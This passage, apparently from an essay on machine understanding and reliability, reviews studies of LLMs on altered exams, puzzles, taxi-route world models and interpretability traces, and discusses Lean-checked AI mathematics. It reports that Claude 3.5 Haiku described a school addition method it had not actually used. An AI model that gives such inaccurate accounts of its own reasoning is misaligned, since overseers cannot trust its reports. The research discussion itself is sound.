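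The change may have made the questions harder for anyone. Suppose the right response to a patient's symptoms is reassurance, and the other options are tests and drugs. In the original question, a student only has to see that reassurance is better than the rest. In the altered one, the student has to be confident that every test and drug is wrong, and may wonder whether the examiner would accept one of them. Bedi and colleagues did not give the questions to doctors or students, so we do not know how much of the drop is due to this added difficulty.

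Even if people would find the altered questions harder, the result matters for anyone who uses a model to fill in forms. A form usually needs an option such as "not stated", and a model that tends not to choose it will enter a value that the report does not contain. Newer models have replaced all six that Bedi and colleagues tested, so the older models' error rates are weak evidence about current products. But a hospital can run the same check by deleting the relevant sentence from some of its reports.

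### Concepts that models define but misapply

GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then failed to complete an ABAB poem. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report this example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, a study of when a good score on an exam written for people shows that a model has grasped a concept.

An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept. A few are enough to test people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher can therefore choose a small set of questions that would catch each of these misunderstandings, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone. A pupil who answers them all correctly has none of these misunderstandings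 and so must understand the concept. The same is true of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do. A model with a stranger misunderstanding could answer every question in the keystone correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

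The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using each concept's definition as its keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept. Asked whether something was an example of the concept, the models were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce an example or edit one.

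In another experiment, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini about 1.5%. The inconsistency was therefore specific to certain models, and some models from early 2025 already largely avoided it.

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. This seems too generous to people. Many students can recite the definition of iambic pentameter but cannot write a line of it, and experts may disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias. The researchers gave examples of errors that they thought no person with the concept would make, but they did not measure how people performed on the same tasks. Some of the errors are certainly strange, and it is hard to imagine a person rhyming "out" with "soft" just after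 explaining the ABAB rhyme scheme.

The study is a good reason not to trust a model with a task just because it can explain the task well or has passed a professional exam. It is less worrying for someone who has tested the model on the task itself. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a test score still holds for other questions drawn in the same way, whatever the model misunderstands.

### The Towers of Hanoi

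In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made harder step by step. Newspapers reported it as evidence that the models could not really reason.

The best known of the puzzles is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

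According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), Apple's researchers found that the models solved the puzzle with a few disks, but broke the rules or repeated moves in a loop beyond about eight. The models also wrote less as the puzzles became too hard for them. They did even worse on a second puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of one actor and one agent have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another pair's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

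Critics raised two main objections. Alex Lawsen and others argued that the models were running into limits on the length of their output, as a full solution with many disks may be too long to write out, and that the same models could write a short computer program that solved the puzzle. The second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can be solved only for up to five pairs. Apple's researchers had included puzzles with six or more pairs and this boat, and had counted the models' failure to solve them as a failure of reasoning.

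Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Towers of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits were not the whole explanation. On River Crossing, the size of a puzzle was a poor guide to its difficulty. Once they used only puzzles that have a solution, the model reliably solved some with 100 pairs. The most difficult puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

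A model's success rate can also collapse suddenly without any sudden change in its ability. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the solution. Its chance of success is 73% with five disks, 8% with eight, and about 1 in 30,000 with ten. On a graph, the model would seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle at around eight disks, although its accuracy on each move stays the same.

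Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, looked at errors move by move. They gave the models a method for solving each puzzle, so the models only had to carry it out. When OpenAI's o4-mini solved the Towers of Hanoi one move at a time, with up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8% on any move. In another puzzle, where the player swaps two rows of draughts pieces by sliding and jumping, the errors were concentrated in a few positions. With 15 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2 made almost no errors in most positions but was wrong more than half the time in some. Different models had trouble with different positions.

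These results fit neither side of the dispute very well. The model can follow the rules, since it gets nearly every move right, but it has not fully mastered the method, because it keeps failing in the same few places. Another system made each move separately, voting on each one, and completed a version of the Towers of Hanoi with more than a million moves.

### When a failure has another cause

Researchers often conclude from a drop in accuracy that a model never understood the principle, but they first need to know that someone who did understand it would have passed. They can find out by testing people on both versions of the questions. If doctors lost 5 points on the altered exam questions and a model lost 35, harder questions would not explain most of the model's drop. If the doctors also lost 35, we would learn very little about the model in particular.

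Wu and colleagues expect that people could cope with the changed rules given enough time, but they did not test this. People do fail some tests of this sort. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary school children how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most worked out an age from the numbers. They could do the arithmetic, but they had learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. A language model that subtracts the small kiwis may have learned the same thing from similar problems.

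Limited computation can also cause a failure. Someone who knows how to multiply two ten-digit numbers will usually get the answer wrong without a pencil and paper. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer at once, it may be unable to carry out a procedure it has learned. This would help explain why reasoning models lost less accuracy than others on the altered medical questions. Extra steps don't always help, though. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to think step by step, its score rose from 23.4% to 38.6% in base 9 but fell from 82.3% to 60.2% in base 8.

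Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker manages to say when tired or in a hurry. Wu and colleagues use this distinction to explain why people who have the general ability might still do badly when the rules are changed. We should allow the same explanation for a model if there is evidence for it, such as the improvement after 16 worked examples.

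The distinction matters much less for reliability. A hospital that gets a wrong entry is no better off if the model could have got it right with more time. But the cause of the failure affects what the hospital should do next. The hospital can provide more computation or a few examples if the model needs them, but more time will not help a model that has learned to look for the wrong thing.

### When a pass has another cause

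Hans also shows how a pass can mislead. Before Pfungst's trials, people had already varied the test by changing the questioner and by asking Hans about numbers, words, dates and music. He kept passing because none of these changes hid the questioner's head. Passing an altered test is evidence against a shortcut only if an animal or model using that shortcut would have failed.

An experiment can change the right condition but change it too little. Von Osten at first allowed only small blinders, and Hans could often see around them. A Berlin newspaper reported that Hans still answered correctly with blinders on, which seemed to rule out the correct explanation, that he was responding to visual cues from the questioner.

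Pfungst had a short list of senses to test, and he started with sight. Nobody has such a list for a language model, which could be relying on any of a huge number of features in the text. Altered questions also become less useful after publication. In 2024, Apple released its templates for making questions with new names and numbers, so a current model that does well on those questions may have been trained on them.

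In a narrow domain, testers can list many of the likely changes. A hospital can ask its radiologists how they might describe heart strain, which older findings they mention, and what they leave out, then test the model on reports with each of these changes. If the model passes, the hospital has measured its reliability over a wider range of reports than before. The hospital still does not know what procedure the model follows, because the LOOK-UP program would also pass if its table included the new cases.

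## What inspection of the model's internals shows

A programmer can tell from the code alone that LOOK-UP uses a table and EQUATION uses a formula. Nobody wrote down a language model's procedure, but researchers can record every number the network computes while producing an answer and try to work out what the numbers represent. This work, known as interpretability research, might reveal a shortcut that no tester thought to look for.

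One common tool is a probe, a simple formula for extracting a fact from a model's internal numbers. For example, researchers could run a model on thousands of radiology reports and look for a formula that uses these numbers to separate the reports that mention a clot from those that do not. If the formula also works on new reports, the numbers contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the numbers and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

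### The Manhattan taxi model

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network could learn the street map of Manhattan from directions alone. They described the city as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and used records of taxi rides to generate routes through it. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N NW NE E". They trained several transformers from scratch to predict the next direction, some on shortest routes and others on routes that wandered at random.

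The network trained on 91 million random routes gave a legal next turn about 99% of the time. A turn is legal if there is a street in that direction. Vafa and colleagues did not think this proved much. They imagined a game in which two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

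A harder test compares two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination still ahead. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so a network that tracks its position should accept the same continuations after both. This network did so in only about half of the cases.

The researchers also had the network generate routes between 6,400 pairs of places, then drew a map on which those routes would be possible, using real streets wherever they could. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. Random mistakes did not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

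Finally, Vafa and colleagues forced the taxi to make detours. At each turn, with 75% probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 51%. They concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

### Looking for the map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, inspected the network trained on random routes to see whether it had a bad map or was using a good one badly. A network with a perfect map could still attempt impossible turns if it kept losing track of its position.

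For each intersection, researchers averaged the network's internal numbers over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections, which left a pattern specific to that intersection. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they looked for the pattern that best matched the network's current numbers. For 99.6% of intersections, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time.

The patterns also reflected geography. A formula fitted to 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.99. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. An untrained network scored about 0.5 on the same test, so training accounts for only part of this result.

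Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network used these patterns. Suppose the taxi is one move from its destination and needs to go north, but would need to go east from another intersection that is also one move away. The researchers removed the pattern for the taxi's real position and added the pattern for the other intersection. In 93% of 200 such cases, the network output the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they added the pattern for a random intersection. In a larger test of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of them.

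A map also has to show where each street leads, so the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which of the 4,516 patterns grew most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of the streets they tested and was among the top five for 93.3%.

The network also represented the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they set the compass to north, the taxi drove roughly north. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. Removing an equally large random part of the network's numbers made no difference. Making legal turns and heading toward the destination therefore depended on different mechanisms.

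### Why the taxi still gets lost

The network represents each position with 1,600 numbers, and the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections occupy only a small part of the available space, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition. On ordinary rides, the pattern for the taxi's true position is strong enough to stand out. If it weakens while noise builds up, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the network then favours turns that are legal there.

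Many of these slips are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so a network that confuses two of them will usually still make a legal turn. It can then correct its position, because it computes the taxi's location mainly from its record of recent positions. When Beckmann and colleagues erased that record on rides of about 30 moves, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

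Vafa and colleagues drew their map using rides much longer than those in training, with the typical destination 32 moves away instead of 9. On these rides, the network reached 81% of its destinations but made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. More than half of the illegal moves happened when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only one in a thousand positions on ordinary rides met both conditions, so the network had had little training on such positions.

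Detours caused the same problem. A single forced turn did no particular harm, but repeated ones kept the taxi far from its destination until late in the ride. Beckmann and colleagues found illegal moves in 25.6% of 10,000 detour rides.

They also found another explanation for the failures on the two-route test. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The network failed because the long continuations were difficult, even though it represented the taxi's location correctly at the start of them.

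To test whether a weak position signal causes the errors, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened it by adding the pattern for the true intersection after every move. The share of stress rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, and the share of detour rides that succeeded rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their diagnosis, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed even with the correct position supplied at every step.

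### What remains of the original claim

The network trained on random routes had a good map of Manhattan, contrary to the original conclusion. The reanalysis did reproduce the original finding about the network's behaviour, which was right. Illegal turns are just as bad for passengers when the network has a good map but uses it badly.

The original claim also holds up better for the other networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position at only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and at 17.1% in one trained on slightly varied shortest routes. Those figures may partly reflect their choice of probe, since Vafa and colleagues had used a different one to identify the current intersection in 91% of examples from the shortest-route network. But that network did badly on their other tests, and it completed none of the detour rides in the reanalysis.

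On ordinary trips, the shortest-route network found the true shortest route 97% of the time between starting points and destinations it had not seen together in training. But when Vafa and colleagues forced a bad turn on an average of one move in a hundred, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at one in ten it fell to 6%. A taxi company could have relied on this network despite the network's poor map if streets never closed, but with regular roadworks it would have done much better with the network trained on random routes.

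Two networks had equally readable internal maps but different error rates. The smaller one, trained on random routes, made illegal moves on 3.3% of stress rides, compared with 8.5% for the larger one. Inspecting only the maps could not have shown which network would be safer to use.

### Addition and diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers trained the taxi networks for one task and had the correct map to compare them with. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. They could then trace which features activated which others as the model answered a prompt. Because the trace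 describes the imitation, they checked it by suppressing or adding features in the real model.

Haiku correctly completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A trace of its computation showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The trace also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both a shortcut and two-step reasoning.

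Queloz and Beckmann discuss two other results from this study. In one, Haiku added 36 and 59 using two pathways. One estimated that the total was around 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method always gives the correct answer if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true total. One sum cannot show that the estimate is always that close, but a user could simply test the model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

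When asked how it had got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one the model had used. Anthropic notes in a plain-language account of the research that people can learn only so much about a model by talking to it. A hospital that asks a model to justify each entry on a form may get a sound medical reason that played no part in producing the entry.

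In the other case, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question was which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku's leading answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that the prompt did not name.

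The trace of Haiku's answer ran through features for preeclampsia. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that Haiku used a representation of the disease in answering that prompt, rather than just associating words in the prompt with words in the answer. It does not show how often the model diagnoses preeclampsia correctly, or whether it would reach its answer in the same way if a patient described the symptoms in her own words.

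### Actors' names in film reviews

Inspection can also show that a model uses a shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a shortcut by making one actor's name appear only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. These names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews.

On reviews with their original names, the model was right 77% of the time. When the researchers inserted the name of the actor it associated with bad reviews, its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54%. Inserting the name of the actor it associated with good reviews reduced its accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When they planted names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that had the misleading name.

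Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the effect of the actor's name to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. These heads responded to the name and pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review. Switching them off greatly reduced the effect and did little harm to the model's performance otherwise.

Queloz and Beckmann use this case to argue that reliable performance can rest on a shortcut. The case is weaker than they suggest, because 77% is not very reliable and the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves. The case still shows that inspection can locate a shortcut well enough to remove it. This would be useful to a hospital whose model had learned to associate one radiologist's name with a particular finding, since few testers would think to change the names.

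### Orbits with and without Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn this force. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

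They did not look inside this network. Instead, they trained it further, on examples of the force on each planet, to see what it would make of a related task. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had already learned something equivalent, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces correctly. It predicted them badly. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five sets of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and some left out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

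The failure depended on details of the design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, instead of supplying positions as ordinary numbers. The network therefore had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to work out.

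Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits with ordinary coordinates, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. When a network was given only the two most recent positions, a probe could read the force from its internal numbers almost perfectly (R² of 0.999). Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because they show the planet's velocity, and the force determines how that velocity changes. When a network was given 100 positions, a probe read the force less accurately (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). This network seemed to fit a curve to the past orbit and extend it, as Kepler might have done.

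The network that resembled Kepler made more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Most people would say that Newton understood orbits more deeply than Kepler, but someone who only wanted to predict a planet's next position would be better off with the network that resembled Kepler. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations very unlike its training, but they did not test this. They also relied on probes alone and did not change the force inside the network to see whether its predictions changed, as the taxi researchers did with position.

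### Sound circuitry, its depth and its hold

These cases show why Queloz and Beckmann want a more detailed account of machine understanding. They define sound circuitry as circuitry that mirrors the parts of a domain that matter to a task and that would, if the model used it, get the task right with corresponding reliability. On their account, whether a model understands what it is doing in a particular case depends on four conditions.

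To be reliable, a model must contain sound circuitry, and the case at hand must activate it. The arithmetic mechanisms in Llama-3, an open model from Meta, respond only to certain ranges of numbers. The circuitry must also be applied correctly. The taxi network failed because it had a good map but sometimes applied it to the wrong place. Finally, the circuitry must control the output. Kim, Valentino and Freitas found a mechanism in language models that correctly identified whether an argument was logically valid, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could override it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd.

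The remedy depends on the kind of failure. A model that lacks sound circuitry needs more or better pretraining, but a smaller adjustment may be enough if the circuitry is present and other mechanisms override it. In a study of models that had to balance brackets, Daking Rai and colleagues raised accuracy from near zero to nearly 100% by amplifying the mechanisms that were already reliable. A wrong answer alone does not show which remedy is needed. GPT-4o's failure to complete the ABAB poem, for example, could have come from any of these faults.

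Queloz and Beckmann separate the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and hold is how reliably the model recruits that circuitry correctly and uses it to control the output. Suppose model A has deep circuitry that is right 99.9% of the time when it controls the output, but it does so in only 90% of cases. In the rest, the model is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 95%. Model B has shallower circuitry that is right 98% of the time and always controls the output, so it is the better choice for a hospital with one kind of form.

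A general mechanism matters more when the cases vary. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, uses the same 28 units in one layer to add ordinary numbers and to answer questions about dates. When asked which month is eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers convert this to the second month, February. Because the mechanism is so general, there is reason to expect correct answers to untested sums, as long as it determines the model's answer.

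People cannot monitor a model's reliability just by checking that it still uses one trusted mechanism. In work described by Queloz and Beckmann, Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that was enough to perform a given task, discouraging each search from reusing connections found earlier. They kept finding different sets with little overlap. An alarm that sounded whenever a model stopped using its usual mechanism would therefore give some false alarms, because the model could be using another mechanism that works just as well.

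### Whether this is still understanding

Queloz and Beckmann say openly that they are redesigning the concept of understanding for machines. Their version is closest to the model-based accounts, and it deals with the objection that a student can have Newton's law somewhere in the brain but regularly misapply it. In their version, this student's knowledge is deep but has little influence on what the student does.

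The new concept drops the expectation that someone who understands a task can also explain it. In Haiku, one set of mechanisms adds 36 and 59 and another describes the schoolbook method. Under the new definition, understanding one of these tasks does not imply understanding the other. A critic could reply that grasping how the parts of arithmetic fit together requires being able to connect the two. Queloz and Beckmann answer that people's understanding is often fragmented too, and that we connect the pieces by explaining things, writing them down and correcting ourselves. This seems right, but it implies that people can unify their understanding, and critics may say that a model that hasn't done so understands less.

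Using the new concept to show that reliability requires understanding raises a more serious difficulty. The definition of sound circuitry already includes getting the task right, so a model governed by it is reliable almost by definition. It is much less clear that every reliable model must have such circuitry. The shortest-route taxi network did very well on ordinary trips, although the researchers found only a poor map inside it. A defender could say that it must have had some other sound circuitry for those trips, but this assumes the conclusion unless someone identifies that circuitry.

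People who hold other accounts of understanding have little reason to change their minds. Finding a map of Manhattan in the rule book would not persuade Searle that the man in the room understands directions. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience will also want different evidence. Interpretability research is more relevant to Block's position, because it can supply some of the information about a machine's workings that he thought an observer needs.

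Sound circuitry is therefore best seen as a new concept that keeps one part of the concept of understanding, the idea that a good grasp of a subject's structure carries over to new cases. This part matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a model, and researchers can study it without agreeing to call it understanding.

### How far the findings reach

The taxi network's world has a fixed list of intersections, and each legal move always leads to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues knew the correct map and could search the network for it. Nobody has a complete description of what a contract lawyer or a radiologist knows, so researchers would not know exactly what to look for in a model that does either job. Liu and colleagues mention the same limitation in their study of orbits, where they could search for force only because Newton had already described it.

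Studies of larger models mostly explain single answers. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes, but even in these they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Where the second network fails to imitate the model, the trace shows only an uninterpretable error. The trace also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, so it could show that an actor's name influenced the verdict on a film but not why the model picked out the name. The researchers present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and don't claim to know how often the model uses them. A hospital needs to know how often, and it can find out more directly by testing the model on the hospital's own reports.

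Most hospitals could not inspect a leading model, because the company that owns it does not give customers access to its internal numbers, so they depend on what the developer publishes. Queloz and Beckmann note that developers increasingly include interpretability evidence in their reports on new models, and they hope such reports will one day certify that a model uses sound circuitry for particular tasks.

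## Systems in which a checker tests every answer

A user who can test each answer does not need access to a model's internal numbers. In some domains, a program called a checker can do the testing. Engineers can then build a system in which the model proposes answers and only those that pass the checker reach the user.

### Generating and checking

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and complete if it never rejects a right one. With a sound checker, every accepted answer is correct no matter what produced it, and a poor model only makes the search longer. For example, when a model looks for two factors of 8,051, a checker can multiply each proposed pair and reject any with a different product.

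When a checker tests every answer, a model's success rate can be a poor guide to whether its accepted answers are right. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, and most of the rest solved special cases. A 9% success rate would be useless in most jobs, but if a sound checker has accepted one of the proofs, the roughly 3,600 failures are no reason to doubt it.

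Failed attempts add to the cost of each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about eleven problems for each one it made progress on, so if the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each result cost about eleven times that much.

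### Limits on what a model can write

Engineers can also constrain a model while it writes. For example, a field on a form might accept only "present", "absent" or "not stated". Before the model picks each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted entry and sets the probability of the others to zero. If the model gave "probable" a probability of 50%, "present" 30%, "absent" 15% and "not stated" 5%, the software would remove "probable" and rescale the rest to 60%, 30% and 10%. The form will always accept the entry, but the entry may be wrong. The same method can force a longer output to follow the grammar of a programming language, so that every bracket closes.

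Type rules work similarly. If a programmer declares that a function returns a whole number, the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, rejects a version that returns a word. But it accepts a function that counts reports when the programmer wanted to count patients, because both counts are whole numbers.

Constraints like these guarantee the form of an answer but not its content. They save time because the system does not attempt outputs that the database could not store. A rule can guarantee content only if someone writes that content into it. In Lean, which most AI systems for formal mathematics now use, a type can state an entire theorem.

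### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces it to a Microsoft project that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 to prove that programs were correct. In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the expression has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a function returns a whole number.

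A talk by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives a small example. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so a proof that 3 is odd has to supply a suitable k. If the proof supplies 2, Lean rejects it, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. If it supplies 1, the proof goes through. To prove that the square of every odd number is odd, the proof starts from n = 2k + 1 and uses the fact that

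n² = (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

The number it has to supply this time is 2k² + 2k, along with a justification of the algebra.

Mathematicians rarely write out every step of this kind. They use commands called tactics, which search for the steps automatically, and AI models now write much of the code. Lean turns all of it into one long expression and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against a fixed set of rules. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. An error by a tactic or a model can prevent it from producing a proof, but cannot get a false theorem accepted if the kernel works properly.

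### The results of 2026

Without such a checker, even specialists can take weeks to decide whether a proof is right. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems by leading experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct and that experts were still reviewing several others. The company had at first believed that its answer to the second problem was correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

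In August OpenAI released ten more results, on problems that had each been open for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) lists fields from high-dimensional geometry to coding theory. This time every result came with a Lean proof, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports. One was the first explicit construction of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite structures cannot approximate in a certain sense. Mathematicians had not known since 1999 whether any existed. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but did not say how many others it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. (The Next Web gives $2,000 as the total for all ten.)

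The October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on the 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. None of the three came with Lean code, though about 45% of the 722 came with some, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics.

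This fits the idea that Lean prevents such errors, but it is almost no statistical evidence for it. The three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would have been in one of those more than half the time. The way Lean's kernel checks formal proofs is a better reason to trust them. If one line of a proof gives a quantity as a − b and a later line uses b − a in its place, the expression no longer has the type that the theorem requires, and the kernel rejects it.

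A proof check also does not test how researchers treat each other's work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over the August results. OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the results' correctness and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

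The kernel checks that a proof proves the statement written in Lean. Somebody still has to compare this statement with the theorem in the paper. Xena Project gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Someone might carelessly write in Lean that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

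People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone restricts a, b and c to positive numbers but accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets this condition, so the statement covers no cases and is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a short proof of it.

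The comparison is harder for some theorems than for others. One October result concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which human experts check carefully. In contrast, Xena Project reports that the statement in the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. It adds that AI wrote the library containing them, and that no human is known to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups.

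The best evidence that Axiom's statement of the theorem is right is that the company's system proved it. Under the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 sporadic groups. If a definition described the wrong group, a real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so no proof could exist. But a proof does not rule out a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be very easy to prove.

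Lean code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Of the 290 October theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Xena Project wrote in mid-November that nobody had yet compared all the statements systematically, though it had no reason to expect the comparisons to fail.

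In *Updates*, the programmer who blogs as gasstationmanager recommends keeping theorem statements in a separate folder and having software confirm that the finished proofs match them. Human experts can then approve the statements without reading the proofs, which may be thousands of times longer.

### Axioms and faults in the checker

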